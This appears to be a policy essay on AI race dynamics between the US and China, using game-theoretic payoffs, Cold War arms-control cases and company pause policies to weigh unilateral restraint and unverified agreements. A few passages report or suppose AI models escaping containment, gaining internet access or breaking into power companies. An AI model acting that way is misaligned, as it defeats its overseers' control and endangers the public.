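A leader that slows down makes its own AI safer, but it also gives the follower longer to build dangerous AI. In Gan's model, which assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 57 percent if the leader puts a steady 2.5 percent of its computing power into research, which is the best constant pace for the world that still keeps the leader ahead. Slowing further to 0.85 percent, just enough to finish first, raises the probability to 72 percent. The follower's AI accounts for 59 of those 72 points.

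Two rules that work at home can even make the world less safe than a full-speed race. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the danger in any month below a limit. An R&D-model lag requires developers to do their research with a model from some months earlier. If Gan leaves the follower out of the calculation, the ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent and the lag lowers it to 68 percent. With the follower racing, the results look very different:

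| Rule in the leading country | Global risk if all danger ends when one country finishes | Global risk if each country carries on until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None: full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| R&D-model lag | 87% | 97% |
| 25% of computing power for safety research, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 5% for research on stronger models, 25% for safety research | 41% | 86% |

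The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, so two countries have highly capable AI instead of one. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 points in the race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag. Limiting research to 5 percent from the start spreads the delay more evenly, so more of it comes while models are still fairly weak.

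A government can also make AI safer without giving up any of its lead. In the table's fourth row, developers shift computing power from customers to safety research, while research on stronger models continues at full speed. This is a smaller sacrifice than a slowdown, although companies would lose a lot of business.

The claim that domestic rules can backfire depends on Gan's assumption, in the middle column of the table, that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's project. If the follower instead continues its project, the ceiling does no extra harm and the lag helps slightly, but neither changes the risk much because it is already close to certain.

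In that case, the risk depends heavily on the follower's own safety practices. If the leader puts 7.7 percent of its computing power into research and 25 percent into safety, the probability of catastrophe is 90 percent when the follower relies on its own slower safety work. It falls to 51 percent if the follower learns at the leader's normal rate, and to 35 percent if the follower keeps its slower programme but also adopts half of the leader's safety findings. A leader that slows down therefore has good reason to give its safety research away. Carlsmith notes that a developer can do this even after dropping out of the race, though some safety findings would also reveal how the developer builds its models.

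### Slowing the rival

Instead of slowing itself, the leader can try to slow the follower, for example with export controls on chips or tighter security at its own laboratories. These measures lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up, whereas any large slowdown by the leader shortens it. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the growth of its research capacity extends it to 13.3 months, and halving diffusion to 14.9. Gan treats the research cuts as a rough stand-in for chip controls and the diffusion cut as a stand-in for better security.

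These gains are modest for large interventions, and the leader benefits fully only if it spends the extra time on safety. Halving diffusion lowers the global risk after a 12-month pause by the leader from 29 to 25 percent. If the leader uses the longer catch-up time to pause for 15 months, the risk falls to 18 percent.

Gan does not model what such measures cost or how the rival responds. A government that loses access to foreign chips might invest more in its own and become less dependent on the leader, which would shorten the leader's window in later years. It might also see the controls as an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count attempts to slow a rival as part of racing, and a rival could easily take the same view. Export controls are therefore awkward to combine with a slowdown meant to win the rival's trust. The government imposing them could reduce this problem by explaining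 in advance what the rival would have to do for the controls to end.

### The case against unilateral restraint

Restraint can leave a less careful developer in front. In Carlsmith's example, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does. If the rival is going to rush anyway, holding back adds 10 points to the risk of extinction and gives the rival control of any future that follows. But if neither country rushes, the risk is only 10 percent, so a country that rushes when its rival would have waited adds 40 points.

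The argument also depends on correctly judging which country is more careful. Both governments may believe theirs is, in which case at least one is wrong. The less careful country would lower the risk by letting its rival go first, though it might still dislike the political result.

A country that stops for good also loses bargaining power. In the running example, a country that is still racing can offer its rival an improvement from 1.0 to 2.5 if both stop. Once the country has stopped unconditionally, its rival already gets 3.2 by advancing alone, so an agreement to pause would leave the rival 0.7 worse off. The country can regain bargaining power only by threatening to start again, and that threat weakens as its laboratories fall behind.

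Some of the work might move elsewhere. If a government forbids its companies to train stronger models at home, they may train them abroad, and ambitious researchers may take jobs with foreign rivals. A government can extend its rules to its companies' foreign operations, but it has less control over where people work. Dangerous research would then fall less worldwide than it does at home, and more of it would happen under governments with weaker rules.

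Carlsmith also worries that democracies could give up a lead to authoritarian states, and thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. He still sees several reasons why someone might drop out of the race. They might refuse to risk destroying humanity themselves, even if somebody else will take the same risk. They might hope to reduce the pressure on others a little, or want to follow the policy they wish everyone in their position would follow. Only the hope of reducing pressure depends on changing a rival's behaviour.

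### A country that is behind

A follower has no lead to give up, so it can hold back only by falling further behind. Its restraint also directly removes less danger than a leader's. In Gan's simulation, a follower that stopped before its models became dangerous would lower the global risk from 80 percent to the 75 percent that comes from the leader alone. The follower's restraint could do more good indirectly if a more secure leader then slowed down, but the leader in the simulation does not react.

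On the other hand, a weak follower gives up less by pausing. In the running example, each country gets half of control if both race. If the follower expected a smaller share, racing against an advancing leader would be worth 0.6 × (1 + 4 × share) − 0.8, compared with 0.6 for pausing. A follower that expected less than a third of control would therefore do better to pause, even if the leader never did.

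That calculation still assumes that a second racing country doubles the risk, from 0.2 to 0.4. If the follower's racing raised the risk only to 0.25, pausing would be better only for a follower that expected less than about 22 percent of control. So a follower with poor prospects and dangerous methods has the strongest reason to stop, but a country only a few months behind may reasonably think it can still win.

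A follower will also find it harder to convince others that its restraint is sincere. If it asks the leader to stop too, the leader may suspect that it only wants time to catch up. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1985, when the United States thought it had finished its nuclear tests before proposing that both sides stop testing.

### Restraint as an invitation

The main reply to the case against restraint is that a rival may hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that holding back makes a rival substantially less likely to race, because it has less reason to fear domination and more reason to believe that mutual restraint is possible.

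In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood developed a strategy for unilateral restraint called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes how a state begins with a conciliatory step that is large enough for its rival to notice, but small and reversible enough not to endanger its own security. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the state takes a bigger one.

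Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, adds that the state should announce its new policy clearly and invite a response without demanding a specific one, since a tense rival will probably see any specific demand as excessive. If the rival does nothing, Bunn advises taking more small steps until the change of policy is impossible to deny. If the rival does something hostile, the state should respond firmly enough to show that it is not weak, but not so harshly that progress has to end.

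In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) tested the idea in the laboratory by having 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of four programmed strategies. The GRIT strategy opened with a general statement of intent, announced its moves and retaliated somewhat when exploited. The other three were a competitive strategy with deceitful announcements, a silent tit-for-tat that copied the other player's last move, and a strategy that cooperated half the time. Both groups and individuals cooperated more with GRIT than with any of the others.

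In the last ten rounds, all four strategies switched to constant, unannounced cooperation, and GRIT's advantage disappeared by the end. The experiment is therefore evidence that honest announcements help while players are still working out each other's intentions, but it does not show that the benefit lasts after circumstances change. The players also learned the result of every round, whereas a government that announces a pause in AI development may not know for months whether its rival has paused too.

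### How likely the rival must be to respond

In the running example, pausing pays if there is more than about a 21 percent chance that the rival will respond in kind, assuming that it always meets racing with racing. With *p* as that chance, the condition is:

2.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) > 1.0

This simplifies to *p* > 0.4/1.9. The threshold is fairly low because the country risks losing 0.4 for a chance to gain 1.5. It applies only if the rival's choice depends on the country's own, since otherwise the country never does better by holding back.

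Osgood's small steps would lower the threshold. Suppose the country loses only a tenth as much, or 0.04, from a trial pause and resumes racing if the rival does not respond. If a positive response leads to a lasting mutual pause, the trial is worthwhile when the chance of that response is above about 3 percent. But a pause that gives up so little may not impress anyone. A rival could also respond with an equally small pause and then carry on as before.

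The rival also needs a reason to join the pause. If it expects the country to stay paused whatever happens, it gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by joining. If it expects the country to resume racing in response, advancing is worth only 1.0. The rival should therefore join if it thinks the country is more than about 32 percent likely to resume. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise to hold back gives the rival less reason to join than a conditional one. In a trust dilemma, the rival already prefers to join and mainly needs reassurance.

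### What rivals did in 1963, 1969 and 1985

Three cases from the Cold War show how differently a rival can react to restraint:

| Who held back | The step | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|
| United States, June 1963 | Kennedy promises no nuclear tests in the atmosphere while others also refrain | The Soviet Union also pauses, and the two countries agree on a partial test ban within about six weeks |
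| United States, November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | The Soviet Union drops its objection to a separate ban and joins a treaty, but secretly violates it |
| Soviet Union, August 1985 to February 1987 | Gorbachev halts all nuclear tests | The United States carries out more than 20 tests |

Kennedy's initiative is the strongest example in favor of GRIT. Bunn describes how the Soviet Union stopped jamming Western radio so that its citizens could hear his speech at American University, and printed the full text in its main newspapers. The two governments agreed on a hotline in less than ten days. Over the following months, both announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and moved some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. They discussed these steps informally beforehand, but neither verified what the other did.

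However, the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that Kennedy's promise held only "so long as other states do not do so", and that he announced test-ban talks in Moscow at the same time. His advisers had sounded out the Soviet government in advance, and the recent Cuban missile crisis had given both sides reason to want calmer relations. The halt also left underground testing available, so weapons development could continue.

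Nixon gave up all biological weapons, but his government did not value them much. According to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), his scientific advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, with little use on the battlefield. The United States could deter attacks with its nuclear arsenal. It began destroying its stocks of biological weapons in 1971, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility.

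By August 1970, American diplomats had seen signs that Moscow, which had insisted that any ban also cover chemical weapons, might accept a treaty on biological weapons alone. A year later, the two countries submitted identical drafts of what became the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Nixon's decision helped change the Soviet position. But a senior Russian scholar later said in an interview that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Restraint can thus change a rival's diplomacy without changing what its armed forces do in secret.

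Gorbachev followed Osgood's advice by continuing his halt on nuclear tests without an American response. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* notes that he had said the halt would last only until the next American test. That test came on April 10, 1986. The Soviet news agency announced the end of the halt the next day, but Gorbachev extended it after the Chernobyl accident.

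In December 1986, Moscow said that the United States had carried out 24 tests during the Soviet moratorium and that the Soviet Union "cannot show unilateral restraint indefinitely" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), an internal document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, recommended resuming tests after the first American test of 1987. The moratorium ended when the United States tested again that February.

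Bidgood and Revill trace the American refusal partly to timing. The Soviet Union had nearly finished modernising its nuclear forces, while the United States was still developing new weapons and would have given up more. Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had already done its tests and that a joint halt would stop America from catching up. His officials also remembered that Khrushchev had halted tests in 1958 and abruptly resumed them three years later. They took Gorbachev's offer for propaganda because he made it public only a day after writing to Reagan.

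The halt did help to revive talks on testing. The two countries ran a joint verification experiment in 1988 and ratified two older nuclear test treaties in 1990. Some scholars also think Gorbachev's persistence gradually reduced Western suspicion. But a country that expected its rival to stop within months would have considered the halt a failure. In a fast AI takeoff, a response that took three years would come too late.

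Bidgood and Revill contrast this with September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, whatever Moscow did. Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. By then the two leaders trusted each other, both countries had largely completed their nuclear programmes, and both wanted to save money. Bush also sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then called him before announcing the withdrawal on television.

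From these cases, Bidgood and Revill suggest that a rival is more likely to reciprocate if the two countries are at similar stages of modernisation and if the step requires a significant sacrifice and is hard to reverse. They acknowledge that three cases cannot establish a general rule. The cases are also too few and their circumstances too different to show whether the chance of reciprocation in AI is above 21 percent. A step that requires a significant sacrifice and is hard to reverse would conflict with Osgood's advice to begin with something small that a state can undo.

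The conditions in AI look more like those of 1985 than those of 1991. The United States and China are still building much stronger models, and neither trusts the other much. American restraint would have one advantage over Gorbachev's. The United States is ahead, so nobody could plausibly accuse it of asking for time to catch up. But a training run in a data centre is much harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion, which other countries can usually detect from far away. An American government might therefore be unable to tell whether an encouraging response from China was real.

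### Companies that pause

AI companies have faced a smaller version of the same choice. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

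Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. According to the new policy, if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer contribute to safety research. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, Semafor reported.

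Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its promise, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, but competitors were already moving quickly when it made the original promise. A government that announced a pause would face similar pressure to abandon it, and its rival would know this. Still, the policy had some influence on others before Anthropic weakened it. GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

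Short pauses are easier to keep. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for safety reasons without waiting for its rivals. But they lasted days or weeks and dealt with OpenAI's own problems, so they are weak evidence of whether a company or a country would hold back for a year while a rival caught up.

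A government can require all of its AI developers to slow down together, but no authority can require the same of the United States and China. Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules within a country than about restraint between countries, though still fairly pessimistic overall.

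## Agreements that rest on trust

The American and Chinese governments could instead promise each other to slow down. This seems to remove the main drawback of slowing down alone, which is that the other side may keep going. But if neither government can check what the other is doing, each has to decide whether to believe the other's promise and whether to keep its own.

### Why a promise leaves the payoffs unchanged

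Suppose both countries in the running example have agreed to pause. A country that keeps its promise gets 2.5 if its rival does the same. If it secretly carries on while its rival complies, which arms control specialists call a breakout, it gets 3.2. If the rival cheats, the country gets 1.0 by also cheating and 0.6 by complying.

No amount of trust makes compliance the better choice. If *q* is the probability that the rival complies, the advantage of cheating is:

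0.7*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.3*q*

More trust makes cheating more attractive with these payoffs. A country gains 0.55 by cheating against a rival that is equally likely to comply or cheat, and 0.7 against one that is certain to comply. Trust gives a government less reason to cheat out of fear but more reason to cheat out of ambition, which is the stronger motive here.

The prospect of retaliation could change this. In the running example, a country should keep to a pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 32 percent likely to respond to cheating by racing again. But the rival has to discover the cheating before the breakout becomes decisive, and without a way to check, it depends on spies, defectors and luck.

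An AI pause would be easy to break gradually, perhaps without anyone in charge ever consciously deciding to cheat. A laboratory could describe work on stronger models as safety research, or a company could keep developing them without telling its government.

### When trust can be enough

The incentive changes if one country racing is nearly as dangerous as two. Suppose the probability of catastrophe with one racer is 0.36 instead of 0.2, just below the 0.4 when both race. Racing alone is then worth 0.64 × 5 − 0.8, or 2.4, and holding back alone is worth 0.64 × 1 − 0.2, or 0.44. Mutual restraint is still worth 2.5 and mutual racing 1.0. This is a trust dilemma, in which a country should comply if it is sure its rival will.

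It has to be very sure, though. By complying, it gains 0.1 if the rival complies and loses 0.56 if the rival cheats. Compliance is the better bet only if:

0.1*q* > 0.56(1 − *q*)

This requires *q* to be above about 85 percent. Small changes in the risk move that threshold a long way:

| Risk of catastrophe with one country racing | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Confidence needed to comply |
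|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.60 | No amount is enough |
| 0.35 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 92% |
| 0.36 | 2.40 | 0.44 | 85% |
| 0.38 | 2.30 | 0.42 | 74% |
| 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 67% |

A government that is 80 percent sure its rival will comply should comply if the risk is 0.38 and cheat if it is 0.36, but nobody can estimate the danger of advanced AI that precisely.

Each government also acts on its own estimate of the risk. A government that puts it at 0.2 still faces a prisoner's dilemma and will cheat, even if the true figure is 0.36. Its rival therefore has to judge whether that government considers the risk high enough to comply, as well as whether it is honest.

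### How confidence wears away

It is hard to be 85 percent confident that a rival will comply, because its leaders must want to comply and their armed forces, agencies and companies must then obey them. A country that is 92 percent sure of each is only 84.6 percent sure of both, just short of the threshold.

Distrust can also defeat a pause that both governments want. Suppose one government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other distrusts it enough to race. It can then be at most 80 percent confident that the other will pause, so it should race too.

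Promises do little to solve this problem. In the trust dilemma above, a country that plans to race gets 2.4 if its rival pauses and 1.0 if its rival races, so it has good reason to promise restraint. So does a country that means to keep its promise. Because both would make the same promise, a rival can learn little from it about whether the country will keep it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument about stag hunts in 1990.

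Domestic politics adds to the doubt about these agreements. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that US-China talks on AI will involve many agencies with overlapping mandates, and suggests that bureaucratic capacity may limit the talks sooner than strategic mistrust does. Leaders also leave office. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and an AI pause might have to last longer.

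### The Biological Weapons Convention

For about twenty years, the Soviet Union broke its promise to give up biological weapons. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975. Members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that had no peaceful justification, and to destroy any they already had or convert them to peaceful use. The treaty set up no inspections. A member that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

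Outsiders could observe very little. A weapons laboratory can use the same microbes and fermenters as a vaccine factory, and the treaty allows research on defences against disease. The most important difference is what the staff intend to do with the product, and satellite images can't show that.

Within two years of signing, the Soviet leadership began building up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that provided cover for military work. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years over whether to believe them. Western governments got their first detailed inside account in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director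 of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union probably cheated partly because it misjudged American intentions. Many Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the United States was cheating too, although it had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that the United States encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. It is hard to tell whether fear or ambition mattered more, and in the running example either is enough to make a country cheat.

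The United States remained secure despite two decades of Soviet deception because biological weapons gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage over a country with a large nuclear arsenal. If breaking an AI agreement could bring a decisive advantage, the deceived country might lose its security in less than two years.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Nuclear explosions are much harder to hide than germs, especially in the atmosphere, where they leave radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 without signing an agreement to do so, as talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year at a time if the Soviet Union also refrained, and Soviet leaders promised not to test unless the Western powers did. The Soviet Union set off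 two more explosions in early November, and then none of the three countries tested for almost three years.

The arrangement weakened before it ended. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. American military leaders wanted to resume, partly because seismologists couldn't reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

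At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb on September 1 and more than 50 over the next two months, including the largest ever detonated. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had warned Khrushchev that new tests would mainly benefit the United States, but Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians.

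American monitors could detect the explosions but not the weeks of preparation before them. The United States answered with an underground test on September 15, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. It could tolerate that delay because a few months of testing could not overturn the nuclear balance. If a party broke an AI agreement, most of a fast takeoff might happen during a similar delay.

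The promise was also vague about what counted as a test. In 1960 and 1961, scientists at Los Alamos secretly conducted 35 experiments in which nuclear material released less energy than a pound of TNT would. The American government decided that these were not weapons tests, but the Soviet government might have disagreed if it had known about them. Under an AI pause, governments would likewise have to decide what counts as work on a more capable model, and each would be tempted to decide in its own favour.

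### The nuclear reductions of 1991–92

The nuclear reductions at the end of the Cold War show that an unverified promise can mostly hold. In September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would destroy all of its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made matching promises that covered artillery shells, mines, short-range missiles and naval weapons. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, Yeltsin confirmed these commitments and added that Russia would destroy a third of its short-range naval warheads and half of those for its anti-aircraft missiles.

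Neither side let the other count its warheads, which are small and easy to hide. Foreign estimates of the Soviet stock differed by many thousands, so outsiders could not make even a rough comparison of before and after. Some of the withdrawals were easier to follow. By May 1992, Russia had moved the short-range warheads in other former Soviet republics back to its own territory, and in July the United States announced that it had completed its withdrawals from overseas bases and ships.

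The United States and Russia both destroyed thousands of weapons. But since 2004, American officials have questioned whether Russia kept all its promises about warheads for its ground forces, and without inspections nobody outside Russia can verify whether it did.

The agreement mostly held because neither side had much to gain by cheating. The United States had few uses for nuclear artillery in Europe once Soviet troops were leaving, and Soviet leaders feared losing control of warheads scattered across republics that were becoming independent. Each side also kept thousands of long-range weapons, so a hidden stock of artillery shells would not have let either dominate the other.

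The running example gives the same result if the prize is small. Suppose control is worth 1.5 instead of 4, and the lone-racer risk is back at 0.2. If its rival complies, a country gets 1.375 by complying and 1.2 by cheating. If its rival cheats, it gets 0.6 by complying and 0.25 by cheating too. So it should keep its promise whatever it expects its rival to do. This case is probably closer to the situation in 1991 than a trust dilemma is, although warm relations between the leaders made it easier to begin.

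### What the United States and China have promised about AI

American and Chinese leaders have exchanged several promises about AI since 2024. None of them commits either country to slow down.

| | American account | Chinese account | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, nuclear weapons | Humans must control the decision to use them | The same | A definition of control, and any mention of AI in early warning or targeting |
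| September 2026, dialogue and incident channel | A dialogue on "SI", with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on "AI", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents" | Which incidents count, who receives an alert and what happens next |
| November 2026, military decisions | No major military operation without a human involved | AI must always remain under human control | A published joint text, and the meaning of "major" and "involved" |

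Joe Biden and Xi made the 2024 statement in Lima, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites a Politico story whose headline called it an "Agreement on AI and Nukes". That description is generous, because the leaders only affirmed a principle about the final decision to launch and left each country free to use AI to interpret radar data or recommend targets. A president with ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning is formally in control but may have little real choice.

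Still, a government would gain very little by cheating on this promise in ordinary times, since few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them. It would be more tempted to cheat if it feared a strike that killed its leaders, because automatic retaliation might then look like its only deterrent.

The two governments next agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to talk about AI. They had not held an official dialogue on it for two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington did not initially issue a parallel statement, which Asia Society takes as an early sign that the two governments were not equally prepared.

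The two sides also described the purpose differently. The Chinese spokesman talked about improving the governance of AI for the benefit of humanity, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent also said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two sides had also differed over the purpose of earlier AI talks, which China treated partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship and the United States treated as a specialised channel for managing risk.

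The September agreement came out of Xi's visit to Washington. The American text is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The American version uses "SI", short for super intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

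The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing's list of outcomes includes no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The disagreement over a name is harmless in itself, but it shows how easily two governments can describe the same deal differently.

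The gaps in substance matter more. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. A government that kept quiet about an accident could therefore deny having broken any promise. According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces also intend to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which sets no date.

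Trump has been openly reluctant to go further. At the September summit he said he did not want to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi has emphasized human control.

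These remarks would affect any future pause. A Chinese official who took them at face value would conclude that Washington thinks the danger of racing alone is far too low for compliance to make sense. Xi's words are more encouraging, but a government that planned to cheat could say the same thing.

The most recent understanding concerns the use of AI in war. On November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both versions appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first might require a person to approve each shot by an automatic anti-drone system, while under the second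 a commander could approve a whole campaign and leave every later decision to machines.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither version. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not describe this as an agreement. The leaders may have reached an understanding that Beijing chose not to publicise, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound more definite than it was. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in its headline that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

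Competition continued around the meeting. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips that Monday, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and the promise on military decisions. He is right in a narrow sense, since a country can keep a human in charge of its weapons while racing to build stronger AI.

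### What unverified promises can still do

An incident channel can be useful even between governments that don't trust each other. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that either government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Suppose an American research model escaped its controls and broke into Chinese power companies. The US government would have a strong reason to tell China quickly and truthfully, because silence might bring retaliation. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War because an accidental explosion would have endangered both.

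However, an attacker could send the same message. Beijing would probably have only hours to decide whether the "accident" was real. A record of honest warnings about smaller incidents would help, and so would officials who already knew each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly before a crisis. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued it for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

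Promises can also help governments form compatible expectations. Aumann argued that a promise in a stag hunt should carry little information, but people often act on promises anyway. When Gary Charness tested the argument in a laboratory experiment published in 2000, players who announced their intentions before choosing usually cooperated. But they were playing for small sums and had much less to fear from a broken promise than a government would.

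Talks could do more by changing what the governments believe about the danger. Bessent expects the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. If American and Chinese testers found the same alarming behaviour in their own models, both governments might raise their estimates of the risk from a lone racer. If those estimates rose from 0.2 to 0.36, a promise might hold where previously no amount of trust could have supported it. Better evidence could also lower the estimates and make cheating more tempting.

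Unverified agreements are best suited to issues where each government would want to comply anyway. Keeping powerful models from terrorists is one, because a government that let the models spread would endanger itself. Keeping humans in control of nuclear launches is another, at least outside a crisis. A pause in frontier AI development is nearly the opposite, since a party that cheated could gain the advantage that both sides fear losing.

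Even a pause that one side breaks might be better for the rest of the world than a full race. In the running example, the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 if one country cheats and 0.4 if both race. But the country that keeps its word gets 0.6 instead of 1.0. After being deceived, it may also refuse a better agreement later, much as memories of 1961 counted against Gorbachev's test halt.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could publish a shared list of the incidents that require a warning, name the offices that will answer at any hour, and issue the Shenzhen understanding as one text in both languages. These steps would not require inspectors, and they would at least make clear to both governments what they had promised.

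## Promising to follow ethics protocols

An agreement to pause AI development fails if one side secretly continues. Ethics protocols avoid this problem because they let everyone continue, so they are far more common than pauses. The United States, China, dozens of other states and most leading AI companies have published at least one.

### How a principle is supposed to stop something

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. Its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can notice when a system behaves in unintended ways and switch it off.

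A promise to follow ethics protocols has no effect until somebody turns it into a procedure, such as a rule that every drone must land if it loses contact with its operator. An engineer then has to build that feature, and a tester has to try it under realistic conditions. If the drone keeps flying, the tester has to report it, and someone with enough authority has to keep the drone out of service.

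This chain can break at any point. The principle may be too vague to rule anything out. The procedure may fail when people need it. For example, according to a headline in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch failed after a model escaped containment in September 2026.

The person who applies the procedure may also have too little time. Critics at a Washington hearing that month warned that AI can pick military targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a system proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs ten minutes to check each one, the officer can properly check only six. The other 54 must wait unless the officer approves them on trust, which a commander under pressure to strike quickly may prefer.

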